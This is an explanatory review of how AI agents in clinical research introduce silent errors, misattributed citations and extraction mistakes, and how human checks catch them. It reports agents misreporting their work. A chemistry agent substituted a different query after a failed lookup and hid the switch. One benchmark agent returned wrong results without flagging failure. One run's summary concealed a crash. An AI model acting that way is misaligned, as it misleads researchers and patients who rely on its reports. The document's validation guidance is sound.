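# Reliability of AI-assisted clinical research: how findings go wrong, how they are validated, and what human review catches

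## What AI agents do in clinical research and where errors enter

Observational clinical research uses records that hospitals, clinics and insurers already hold. Researchers compare patients whose doctors made different choices, or look for traits associated with better or worse outcomes, but do not assign treatments themselves. Such a study has usually needed a clinician with a question, someone to search the literature, a programmer who knows the database, a statistician, and a lot of time. AI agents now do parts of that work, and some systems attempt all of it.

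An agent is a language model (a program that produces text and computer code from instructions) that plans steps, uses tools and runs code with little or no human input between steps. Often the model itself only writes text. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) describes how the model writes a structured command, a surrounding program executes it, for example on a database, and the result is added to the text from which the model produces its next command. A pipeline is the chain of steps from research question to written result, whether agents do all of the steps or only some.

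Such systems have been used in published medical research. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research*, Frisch, Fronstin and Zema (2026) used a commercial agent to estimate how common six conditions are, based on US insurance claims covering 59 million people. An agent ran the literature search for *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI-assisted heart imaging, and went through the titles of 1,415 records. In *Recurrence After Primary Lumbar Discectomy*, an ordinary 2026 single-hospital study of slipped discs that come back after surgery, Yıldızhan, Rakip and colleagues used Anthropic's language model Claude to help with their statistical code, and checked the results against the source data themselves.

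### One study, step by step

In a hypothetical study, a clinician wants to know whether drug A prevents hospitalization for heart failure in people with type 2 diabetes better than drug B does.

The first step is to make the research question specific by defining the patients, the comparison, the outcome and the time period. Clinicians used to do this with colleagues. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents CARIS, a system tested on three prediction studies. In CARIS, an agent asks the user questions by chat and drafts the study's purpose, design and methods from the answers.

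The next step is to learn what earlier studies found. A person would search PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and read abstracts for days. The CARIS agent extracts keywords from the draft plan, runs the search, scores each article for its similarity to the proposed study and gives the user the ten most relevant to read. Other agents work on a much larger scale. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* reports that the developers of otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews, claim to have done twelve work-years of reviewing in two days. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) mentions the Virtual Biotech, which uses up to 37,000 agents to review published trials.

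The next step is to build the cohort, the group of patients whose records the study analyses, by applying rules for entry and follow-up. Say the hospital has records for 10,000 people with diabetes, and the rules (over 40, a first prescription of A or B between 2015 and 2020, no earlier heart failure) leave 2,500. A programmer used to turn such rules into database queries. Now the agent reads the description of the database's tables, writes the queries, runs them and saves one table for the analysis. The team sets aside 500 of the 2,500 patients as a held-out cohort, which it uses only once, to test a finding after settling on it. Of the remaining 2,000 patients, suppose 1,000 took each drug.

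An analysis plan specifies the patients, variables and statistical methods before anyone looks at outcomes. The plan here names one outcome, the first admission for heart failure, and six variables to adjust for. Naming a single outcome makes it harder for researchers to try several and keep the one that looks best. Statisticians used to write these plans. CARIS takes 2 to 2.5 hours to draft both the plan and the ethics committee application, with a person reading and correcting them. Experts asked for 19 changes across the three studies, and nearly four in five concerned the study design, the analysis methods or how validity was judged.

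The plan includes the six variables because of confounding, which arises when something other than the treatment differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Suppose that neither drug has any effect, and that 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients are hospitalized whichever drug they take. If four in five people on drug A are under 65, but only one in five on drug B, then 7% of the A group and 13% of the B group will be hospitalized. Drug A will appear to cut hospitalizations almost in half, although the difference is due entirely to age.

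The agent also writes the script that cleans the table and fits the models, which a statistician or programmer used to write. It runs the script, reads any error message and tries again. The script produces the results, which clinical papers report using a fairly fixed set of measures.

A Kaplan-Meier curve shows, over time, the share of patients who have not yet had an event such as a hospital admission, and it accounts for patients the study loses track of. If a study starts with 100 patients and ten are admitted in the first year, the curve falls to 90%. Then 40 move away. Of the 50 who remain, five are admitted in the second year, which is one in ten, so the curve falls to 90% of 90%, or 81%. Counting 15 admissions among 100 patients would give 85%, because that count assumes that nobody who moved away was admitted.

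The hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another over follow-up. In the invented study, the drug A group has 99 first admissions in 3,300 patient-years, and the drug B group has 132 in the same number of patient-years. The rates are therefore 30 and 40 per 1,000 patient-years, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.75. Researchers usually estimate the ratio by Cox regression, which can adjust for other variables. Here the two groups are alike in age and the other five variables, so adjustment does not change the ratio.

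The p-value for this difference is 0.03. If the drugs did not differ at all, a gap at least this wide would turn up by chance in about 3 of 100 such studies. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, though it is often misread that way, and its calculation assumes the data are correct.

For models that predict individual patients' risk, concordance is the share of comparable patient pairs that the model ranks correctly, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if a model gives the higher risk to the patient who was hospitalized first in 70 of 100 comparable pairs, its concordance is 0.70. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave their agent blood protein measurements from 500 people and asked it for a survival model. On the half of the data reserved for testing, that model's concordance was 0.796, compared with 0.615 for a model that used only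 age and sex.

Teams differ in how much of this work they give to AI. In *Prognostic Circulating Cytokine Panels for Metronomic Chemotherapy in Metastatic Gastrointestinal Cancer*, Claude computed the risk scores and the concordance, while the researchers ran the Kaplan-Meier and Cox analyses themselves.

In the last step, CARIS drafts the paper in 5 to 10 minutes, with tables, figures and references, based on a standard reporting checklist. The modelling before that took between 5 minutes and 10 hours, depending on how many models and sets of variables the user wanted to try. Frisch and colleagues estimate that they saved 80% to 90% of the time conventional programming takes. But programmers and statisticians presumably used to spend some of that time looking at the data and noticing problems.

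### Crashes, wrong questions and silent errors

An AI pipeline can fail visibly when its script crashes. *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists missing software libraries and data that do not fit the code among the causes of such failures in a system that goes from idea to manuscript. A crash delays the work but seldom misleads anyone, because it produces no result.

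An agent can also produce a correct analysis of the wrong question. Frisch and colleagues used the same wording to request the prevalence of each of six conditions by age group, and by gender within each age group. For two of the six, acute myeloid leukemia and elevated lipoprotein(a), an inherited risk marker in the blood, the agent proposed to break the figures down by age and by gender separately. Even if every number were right, a reader could not use such a table to compare women aged 45 to 54 with men of the same age. The platform stops at four points for human approval, and the researchers corrected both cases at the first, where the user confirms the question. A reviewer who knows the question and reads the proposal carefully can catch this kind of error without reading the code.

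A silent error is a mistake that lets the code run but produces a plausible, wrong result. Roberts and colleagues found several when they gave their agent data from a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. Some participants had never had an amyloid PET scan, which shows deposits of a protein typical of the disease, so their cells in the table were blank. The agent at first treated the blanks as zeros, which fall below the threshold for a positive scan, and so counted these participants as having no amyloid. Over ten runs, the researchers also found that the agent had counted duplicate records as separate observations and used a threshold from the literature instead of the study's own. They eliminated these errors with more explicit instructions and a cleaned dataset, but only after repeatedly running the analysis and auditing the output.

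*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in general data analysis, outside medicine. It examined the failures of DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its own work as it goes, on 1,054 benchmark tasks. DS-STAR scored zero in 580 runs. In 405 of those (70%), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure, and in 84 it delivered nothing. In one task that called for two top-five rankings side by side, an agent joined them without a rule for matching their rows and produced a tidy table of 25 rows, most of them meaningless.

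These figures come from one fairly cheap model on test problems, so they are a poor guide to how often a stronger agent goes wrong on hospital data. Yan and colleagues also use a broader definition of silent errors, and the largest group in it is wrong choices of scope or data, some of which would count here as answers to the wrong question. The proportion of failures that raise an error to those that don't probably does carry over. An agent that repairs its code until the script runs will remove most crashes, but nothing prompts it to fix a wrong result that raises no error.

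The same goes for the person who receives the output. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested openly available models on preparing data from a long-running survey and compared the results with a correct version. Simple regressions on data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same coefficients as the correct data. The scripts of the weakest, Ministral 3 14B, also ran without warnings, and its variables looked well formed. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset revealed the mistakes, and someone running a new study has no correct dataset to compare against.

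### How an early error travels

Missing data could explain drug A's hazard ratio of 0.75. For example, 250 of the 1,000 patients on drug A might have moved, soon after their first prescription, to a clinic that does not report admissions to the database. Their admission field would be blank, and the code would read a blank as "no admission". The other 750 patients would account for 2,475 of the 3,300 patient-years and all 99 admissions, which is 40 admissions per 1,000 patient-years, the same rate as on drug B. The data would then show no benefit, and the apparent benefit would come entirely from counting the 250 unobserved patients as having no admissions.

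No later step corrects this error. The Kaplan-Meier curve for drug A runs too high because the table doesn't show that anyone dropped out. The Cox regression is correct for the table it receives. The p-value is still 0.03 because it accounts for chance, not for errors in the table. The agent may then search the literature for a reason why drug A protects the heart, find a plausible one, and write a fluent discussion. In a University College London test, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a coding error reversed one hazard ratio, and the agent confidently gave a clinical explanation for the reversed finding.

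People also make mistakes with blank cells, and those mistakes carry into later steps in the same way, but two features of an agent's pipeline make the problem worse. First, later steps often work from a summary of earlier ones. If the summary lists 2,000 patients with complete outcomes, it no longer shows which rows had blanks. Yan and colleagues point out that an unsupported reading can then go unchallenged while further computations come to depend on it. Second, the pipeline lacks handovers. When a programmer passed the cohort to a statistician, the statistician could ask why a quarter of the patients on one drug never saw a doctor again. Ahn observes that the freedom that makes an agent fast also lets an error spread across a larger workflow.

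### Three checks on a finished finding

Validation on new patients tests whether the finding holds outside the data that produced it. For drug A, the 500 held-out patients would be of little help because they come from the same database and pass through the same code, so the blanks would probably produce the same false benefit. An external cohort (held-out patients from another hospital, country or period) is more likely to expose the error, unless its records have the same gap.

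Expert review depends heavily on what the experts see. The error in the drug A study may be a single line of code, and the finished paper contains no trace of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the makers of 24 automated research systems, most of them for computing research, had released. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers for any random step) that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

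Review by AI models is the cheapest of the three, and a model can go through every line of a long script in minutes. But the reviewing model may tend to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the script. Only a test with known errors can show whether it would flag a blank that the first model treated as a zero.

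## Checking the literature and patient data an agent collects

A study can go wrong before the agent writes any statistical code. The agent may cite a paper that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, copy the wrong number from a published trial, or misread a doctor's note about a patient. Someone can check for each of these errors by looking up the source and comparing it with the agent's output.

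### Citations

Some language models still invent references. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test on intensive care for brain and nerve conditions, 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok matched no real publication. Many of these had plausible authors, a recognizable journal and consistent volume and page numbers, so spotting them required a database search. The rate depends heavily on the model. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a comparison of nine AI models on surgical information, found that five invented no references. Grok 4 was one of the five, but Grok 3 invented 34% of its references.

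Newer models that search the web more often attach a real identifier to the wrong paper than invent a reference. Shin, Lee and colleagues measured this in an August 2026 preprint, summarized in Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026). They had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. They found problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's. At about 30 references per review, that is three or four bad ones from GPT-5.5 and nearly nine from each of the others. In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article, while only 0.6% were pure inventions.

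If a reference gives the wrong article number, a person who searches by title may still find the right paper, but an agent that fetches the article by number will read the wrong one and may take a threshold or a risk estimate from it. Yesil Science describes these errors as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, but that is a separate fault. A reference can be correct in every detail and still not support the sentence it follows, and a person or program has to read the paper to find out.

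Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check in which a language model verifies each reference in several steps. Experts had judged 270 references and found 62 faulty. The checker caught 60 of the 62, including every invented or misattributed one, and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones. The check is accurate enough to run on every draft, although the test covered only cardiology. Complete research systems need it too. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, Shi compared six that write medical papers and found that 2.9% to 36.8% of their references were hallucinated.

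Invented references also reach print, where the next agent may find them. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited almost 2.5 million open-access papers. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number and left out the other 23%, mostly websites, books and reports, according to beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The timing fits the spread of language models, but the researchers also consider paper mills and changes in journal indexing possible causes, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

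One in 277 is a small share, but the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. An agent is especially likely to pick up a claim together with its reference from a review article. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, Topaz described one paper in which 18 of 30 references were fake, and said that some invented references already appear in systematic reviews that inform care.

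### Numbers from published trials

A meta-analysis of deaths requires copying the number of patients and deaths in each group from every trial. Suppose that in one trial 40 of 100 control patients and 30 of 100 treated patients had died by day 28, and that 38 of the treated patients had died by day 90. The risk ratio at 28 days is 0.75. If an agent takes the treated patients' deaths from the 90-day column by mistake, it gets 0.95, and most of the benefit disappears. Both death counts are in the paper, so a search for invented figures would miss the error.

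Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, report an early test of data extraction from sepsis trials. They ran it in May and June 2024, so the models (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are now out of date. Each model read 36 studies used to answer five questions in Japan's sepsis guidelines, and filled in 504 table cells on the studies' background and 208 on their outcomes. The researchers repeated the whole exercise twice, weeks apart. Two reviewers compared the results with data that guideline members had extracted by hand, and corrected the hand-extracted data where the original papers showed it to be wrong.

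Claude did best on outcomes, with 80.7% of cells free of error and the rest wrong or missing. ChatGPT-4o scored 64.4% and Gemini 27.8%. All three did better on background information, at 82% to 92%, but in that category the reviewers counted a cell as free of error if roughly 80% of its content was right.

Most of the outcome errors were blanks. In the first session, with the plain instructions, Claude missed 26 outcome values that were in the papers and gave three wrong or invented values. ChatGPT-4o missed 62 and gave 13 wrong or invented values. Gemini, the least accurate model, missed 136 but gave only six wrong or invented values. A person can see a blank and fill it, but blanks become dangerous when the pipeline silently drops every trial that has one, or reads them as zero, as Roberts and colleagues' agent did with missing brain scans.

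Telling a model to find problems in its own answer did not reliably fix its errors. It raised Gemini's share of correct outcome cells to 63.0%, but Claude's outcome errors rose from 31 to 47 in the first session.

*From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 67 trials of a treatment for Parkinson's disease that passes a weak current through the scalp. The models were OpenAI's o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model read the trials' descriptions on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and recorded details such as the type of stimulation, the part of the brain it targeted and the length of sessions. Average accuracy, measured against experts' annotations, ranged from 93.7% to 98.9%.

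Some of the improvement since 2024 is surely real, but the task was also easier. The models read a short registry entry with no results tables and reported what the researchers planned to do to patients, which is closer to the background cells in the sepsis test. This study is therefore not a good reason to expect 94% to 99% accuracy on deaths per treatment group.

### Why agreement between models misses shared errors

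Reviewers can save work by having two models extract the same data and checking only where they disagree. Young and colleagues tested how well agreement indicates accuracy. For the targeted brain area, pairs of models gave identical text only 48.6% of the time, mostly because they worded the same answer differently. When the researchers matched answers by meaning, agreement rose to 97.0%, close to the 95.5% accuracy measured against the experts.

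That is encouraging, but all four models misclassified one of the trials. Comparing their answers could not have exposed the error, because a comparison only identifies cells where the answers differ.

Reviewing only the cells where two models disagree can miss errors they share. For example, two models might each fill in the same 1,000 cells and disagree on 40, which a person then settles correctly. If the models share no errors, the table is now correct. If they also gave the same wrong answer in 30 other cells, 3% of the table is still wrong, and nobody has looked at those cells. The agreement rate is 96% in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them without outside information about the right answers.

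Shared errors would matter less if models went wrong independently. Two models that were each wrong in 5% of cells would then both be wrong in only about 0.25% of them, and not always with the same answer. But models learn from overlapping text, and in this study all four received the same instructions and the same description of each trial, so an ambiguous phrase could mislead all of them at once. (AI models that review a finished study can share errors for similar reasons.)

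High overall accuracy can also hide the problem. The models agreed 99.3% of the time on whether a trial used brain stimulation, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.50. Nearly every trial in the set used it, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored almost as well. The few trials where the answer is "no" are the informative ones, and a model can get several of them wrong with little effect on its average.

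### Patient characteristics from clinical notes

Much of the patient information a study needs is recorded only in free text, such as whether a drug caused a rash, how bad it was, and whether the patient was treated for an earlier heart attack at another hospital. Agents now read these notes. Walsh, in *5 'heavy lifts' of deploying AI agents*, describes one that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy and sends its reports to clinicians and research coordinators for review. Kate Kellogg, a lead author of the study behind the article, says the agent finds side effects as accurately as coordinators who read the charts, and more consistently.

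Anyone who wants to use such labels in an analysis needs to know the label's sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition whom the agent flags) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the agent leaves unflagged), measured on patients like their own. A claim that the agent is "as accurate as chart review" is not enough, because it gives neither figure.

Suppose a condition affects 5% of 20,000 patients, and the agent's label has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. The condition doubles the risk of hospitalization, from 10% to 20%. The agent then sorts the patients like this:

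| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Hospitalized | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,470) | 900 | 570 | 237 | 16.1% |
| Not flagged (18,530) | 100 | 18,430 | 1,863 | 10.1% |

Of the 1,470 flagged patients, 570 (39%) do not have the condition. They have the ordinary 10% risk, which lowers the flagged group's average to 16.1%. Dividing that by the unflagged group's 10.1% gives a risk ratio of about 1.6, although the true ratio is 2.0.

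The label is right for 97% of patients, which is about the accuracy the four models reached on registry entries. It produces so many false flags because 19,000 patients do not have the condition, and 3% of them is 570, compared with 900 true cases. For a rare condition, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. An agent that found every true case at 97% specificity would give a risk ratio of only 1.64. Raising specificity to 99% and leaving sensitivity at 90% would give 1.82.

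If the researchers use the label to select patients, 39% of their cohort does not have the disease they are studying. If they adjust for the label instead, they remove only part of the confounding.

Label errors can create a false association as well as weaken a real one. In the example above they can only weaken the finding, because they are unrelated to hospitalization, but in real records the two are often related. Hospitalized patients tend to have longer notes, with more passing mentions of diseases that a doctor suspected and ruled out. Suppose the condition has no effect and everyone's risk is 10%, but the agent wrongly flags 6% of the condition-free patients who are later hospitalized and 3% of the others. The risk is then 13.4% in the flagged group and 9.7% in the unflagged group, so the agent's reading errors alone produce a risk ratio of nearly 1.4.

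### A failed lookup that became an answer

*An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026), a September 30, 2026 story in the trade publication PharmaVoice, describes a chemistry agent that made a small error and continued working. The agent's question was whether a particular molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system. The case is probably older than the story, because *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) described an agent that made an error on the same kind of question almost two years earlier.

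That agent, which ran on GPT-4o, had a tool for predicting side effects from a molecule's structure, written as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES. The agent put the word "SMILES:" in front of the string, and the tool rejected it as invalid. The agent then tried a second tool, meant to tidy up such strings, but left the extra word in and got the same error. Next it asked a general question-answering tool about compounds with "isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". The tool returned a cautious text about possible toxicity in such compounds, from which the agent wrongly concluded that the molecule had a known liver side effect.

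The tools had reported the failure twice. The error became hidden only when the agent replaced a question about one molecule with a question about a vague class of molecules, then gave a final "yes" without mentioning the switch. In a longer pipeline, that "yes" might have removed a drug candidate from a list.

Yu and colleagues had a chemist review the agent's wrong answers and measured how often each type of error occurred, but not how often an early slip changes a later decision. On specialized tasks like this one, the agent made 102 errors. Over 99% came from tools that returned wrong information, so the stray prefix can account for one case at most. The tools also helped overall, with the agent answering 70% of 50 side-effect questions correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4o alone. The case is better read as an illustration of how a lookup error spreads than as evidence that formatting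 slips are common.

Agents have improved a lot since 2024, but the underlying fault remains. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found that recent drug-discovery agents handle single lookups and standard calculations reliably but struggle with tasks of seven or eight dependent steps. They drop a qualifier from the original question halfway through, or work on the wrong subject without detecting the mistake.

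### A checking procedure

The researcher should first make every number and label traceable. The agent stores the document's identifier, the exact passage or table cell, and the value it took from there. Young and colleagues' instructions required supporting quotes from each trial's description. A simple program can then confirm that the identifier belongs to the named document, that the passage occurs in it and that the number occurs in the passage. When a lookup fails, the agent should record the value as missing and not look for a substitute. These rules would stop most invented values and the error with the liver side effect. An agent could still use the 90-day deaths, so a person has to read the passage behind any number the main result depends on.

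The second step is to extract everything twice, with the second extractor unable to see the first one's answers. A different model with differently worded instructions is better than a repeat run, and a person is better still for the main outcomes. Repeat runs reveal cells where a model's answers change. ChatGPT-4o, for example, gave consistent answers across the three sepsis sessions for only 44.8% of outcome cells. But consistent answers can still be wrong, since Gemini was more consistent, at 56.9%, and less than half as accurate.

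Then someone checks a random sample by hand, and the sample has to include cells on which both extractions agree. In the 1,000-cell example, a random 100 of the 960 agreed cells would contain about three shared errors. For patient labels, the person reading charts needs some from both flagged and unflagged patients and should not know which are which. Among 200 flagged patients in the table above, about 78 would not have the condition. Among 200 unflagged patients, only one would have it, so estimating sensitivity takes many more charts. Two people should read each chart if possible. In the study by Oami and colleagues, two reviewers judged whether each outcome value was right. They agreed on only 76% to 87% of cells, depending on the model, and a third person settled the rest.

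The last step is to correct the result for the error rates that the sample revealed. For prevalence, the formula is

true prevalence = (share flagged − false flag rate) / (sensitivity − false flag rate),

where the false flag rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example, the agent flags 7.35% of patients, and (7.35 − 3) / (90 − 3) gives back the true 5%.

The risk ratio takes two equations, one for each row of the table. About 61.2% of flagged patients and 0.54% of unflagged patients have the condition. If *a* is the risk with the condition and *b* the risk without it, then

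0.612*a* + 0.388*b* = 16.1%, and 0.0054*a* + 0.9946*b* = 10.1%.

Solving them gives an *a* of about 20% and a *b* of about 10%, and so the true ratio of 2.0.

The corrected prevalence is uncertain because the agent's error rates are estimated from a sample of charts. If the reviewers read the charts of 200 patients without the condition and find that the agent wrongly flagged six, the estimated false flag rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from under 2% to about 7%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. The researcher should include this uncertainty in the reported interval, and the number of charts to read depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. The equations also assume that the agent misreads the notes equally often for patients who later have the outcome and patients who don't. To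 test that, the reviewers have to measure the error rates separately in each group.

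## Checking the cohort and the statistical code

Once the data are ready, the agent turns the analysis plan into code that selects the patients and fits the models. This code is harder to check than a citation or a number copied from a trial, because there is no source document to compare it with. A reviewer has to read the code or already know the right answer.

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, the University College London study with the reversed hazard ratio, is a known-answer test, a trial of an agent on a study whose correct result is already established. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a published eye study 27 times, and wherever a result was off, they read the script to find out why.

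The original study, published in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2021, followed 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the center of the retina. Patients receive repeated injections into the eye, and clinics measure their vision by the number of letters they can read on a chart. The data and the original script, written in the statistical language R, are public.

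The agent worked in three modes: Chat, an ordinary conversation; Code, which writes and runs scripts on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most freedom and can choose its own programming language. The researchers ran each mode three times at each of three levels of guidance, for nine runs per level. At the first level, the agent only proposed research questions. At the second, it received definitions of three outcomes, wrote its own analysis plan and carried it out. At the third, it received a plan that the researchers had written from the original paper's methods. The second and third levels included an analysis, and 17 of those 18 runs finished.

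The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters. For this outcome, the table shows the cohort, the hazard ratio for starting vision and the concordance reported in the runs.

| Plan and mode | Eyes | Hazard ratio | Concordance, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 | 0.749 |
| Agent's plan, Chat | 5,794 in all three | 1.075 twice, one crash | 0.749 twice, 0.700 in a rerun |
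| Agent's plan, Code | 5,794 in all three | 1.075 in all three | 0.749 in all three |
| Agent's plan, Cowork | 5,978 twice, 5,794 once | 1.427 twice, 1.329 once | 0.668 |
| Researchers' plan, Chat | 5,978 in all three | 1.260, 1.219, 1.430 | none |
| Researchers' plan, Code | 5,978 in all three | 1.264, 1.436, 1.430 | 0.753 |
| Researchers' plan, Cowork | 5,978, 5,809, one failed run | 1.433, 1.261 | 0.867 |

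### The 184 missing eyes

Seven of the nine runs that followed the agent's own plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The researchers traced the loss to a strict inequality. If a rule includes its upper limit, the code needs "less than or equal to". With "less than", the script still runs normally but drops every eye exactly at the limit. That can be a lot of eyes, because vision scores are whole letters and follow-up is usually in whole days, so many eyes can share one value.

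The error hardly changed the results. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run. One Cowork run included all 5,978 eyes and another included 5,794, but both gave a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nobody could have spotted the missing 3% of eyes from the results.

It could easily have mattered. In the invented study of drugs A and B, suppose the plan counts admissions from the day of the first prescription onward, but the script keeps only patients with more than zero days of follow-up. If 30 of the 132 patients admitted on drug B were admitted on that first day, and nobody on drug A was, the script drops those 30. Although they are only 1.5% of the 2,000 patients, dropping them lowers drug B's rate from 40 to about 31 admissions per 1,000 patient-years. The hazard ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.97, so the apparent benefit of drug A almost disappears. The size of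 the error depends on which patients are missing, so their number is a poor guide to it.

The boundary error disappeared with the researchers' more explicit plan. According to the paper's text, all completed runs with that plan had the right number of eyes, but its table contradicts this by listing 5,809 for one Cowork run. Only that run's log would show which is correct.

### A variable that should have stayed out

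In their plan, the researchers told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model and explained why, but the agent included it in all eight completed runs with that plan. In four of them, the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, so five extra letters of starting vision appeared to raise the rate of reaching 70 letters by about a quarter instead of the original 43%. In the other four, it was between 1.430 and 1.436, close to the original. The agent made the same mistake in one run with its own plan, contrary to that plan's instructions, and got 1.329.

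The general reason for leaving out such a variable is that it depends on what happens after the study starts. Suppose three in four eyes with good starting vision have few injections, but only one in four eyes with poor starting vision do. Suppose also that 70% of eyes with few injections reach the target and 30% of eyes with many do, whatever their starting vision. Then 60% of good-vision eyes reach the target, compared with 40% of poor-vision eyes, a ratio of 1.5. A model that adjusts for injections compares eyes with few injections only with each other, and does the same for eyes with many. Within each of these groups, good-vision and poor-vision eyes reach the target at the same rate, so the ratio becomes 1.0 and starting vision appears not to matter.

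The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of confounding by age, where adjustment was correct. But a patient's age is fixed before a doctor prescribes anything, while the number of injections depends partly on how the eye is doing. The data table doesn't show that difference, so a statistician has to put it in the plan, and the code has to follow the plan.

The paper isn't quite consistent about what the plan required. The text describes an explicit exclusion, while a note to the results table calls the injection count a required variable that the agent failed to treat as changing over time. Both descriptions would fit if the count belonged in the data but not in the model's formula. In any case, the agent reproduced the structure the plan described but missed the exclusion. The researchers suggest that language models reproduce what a plan includes more reliably than what it deliberately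 leaves out.

### Extra rows and a reversed effect

To let a Cox model use variables that change during follow-up, a script can split each eye's follow-up into rows, one for each period in which the values stay the same. The original analysis had 35,949 rows, or about six per eye. One Cowork run with the researchers' plan used Python instead of R and split the follow-up into 83,088 rows, or about 14 per eye. Its concordance was 0.867, compared with 0.749 in the original analysis.

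Extra rows can raise concordance if a program counts them as extra patients. Suppose one eye reaches 70 letters after one year, a second after two years, and a third not at all in ten years. A model correctly puts the third eye last but gets the first two in the wrong order, so two of the three pairs are right and the concordance is 0.67. If the third eye's follow-up is split into five rows that all end after the second year, and the program treats each row as a separate eye, the same model gets ten of 11 pairs right and the concordance rises to 0.91.

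A reader would probably conclude from 0.867 that the model is very good. The only sign of a problem is the row count, which appears in the script's log but not in the results.

The reversed hazard ratio came from the same run. The second outcome was how long an eye stayed at 70 letters or above. According to the run's summary, better starting vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter time, which is the opposite of what the original study found. Someone should have checked the script after reading the word "paradoxically".

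The direction of a hazard ratio is easy to misread even when the code is right, because it depends on which event is being analyzed. A hazard ratio above 1 is favorable for the first outcome, where the event is reaching 70 letters, but unfavorable for the second, where the event is falling below 70.

### One finding in two units

Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 where the original had 1.434. This looks like a large error, but the difference is almost entirely one of units. The original ratio is for five extra letters of starting vision, and the agent's is for one. Hazard ratios multiply, so the ratio for five letters is

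1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 × 1.075 = 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44.

(Adding 7.5% five times would give 1.375, which is wrong because each letter raises a rate that the previous letters have already raised.)

The concordance in these runs was 0.749, the same as in the original, because changing the units doesn't change the order of the patients' risks. The agent also copied its number correctly from the log into the summary. But a reader or another agent could later compare 1.075 with other studies' ratios for five letters, and starting vision would then appear to raise the rate by 7.5% instead of 43%.

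### Good plans, repeat runs and good summaries

All nine plans the agent wrote for itself named Kaplan-Meier curves and Cox regression, the methods of the original study, and covered the main groups of variables. The two plans the researchers liked best led to the worst analyses. One specified modeling vision in steps of five letters, but its script sorted vision into categories and crashed. The other, the most detailed of the nine, ruled out using the injection count, but its script included it. The vaguest plan produced the right cohort and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to conclude that planning and coding ability are unrelated, but these cases show that approving a plan does not verify the code.

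Rerunning the analysis would not have helped much either. All six Chat and Code runs with the agent's own plan lost the same 184 eyes, and the three Code runs agreed on the cohort, the hazard ratio and the concordance to the last reported digit. Agreement between runs can't reveal an error they share, as is also true of models that extract data from papers. Runs in a different mode or with a more explicit plan did disagree, and those disagreements pointed to real errors.

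A clinician also rated the 17 written summaries against the original paper for interpretation, clinical implications and agreement with its findings. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria, but three of those eight came from runs with 184 missing eyes. Another run produced an accurate hazard ratio for starting vision, but its summary described the drug aflibercept as better at getting eyes to 70 letters, an outcome on which the original study found no difference between the drugs. The summary of the run that crashed reported numbers from a corrected rerun, not from the script a reviewer would have opened first, and did not mention the crash.

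### Assumptions that nobody tested

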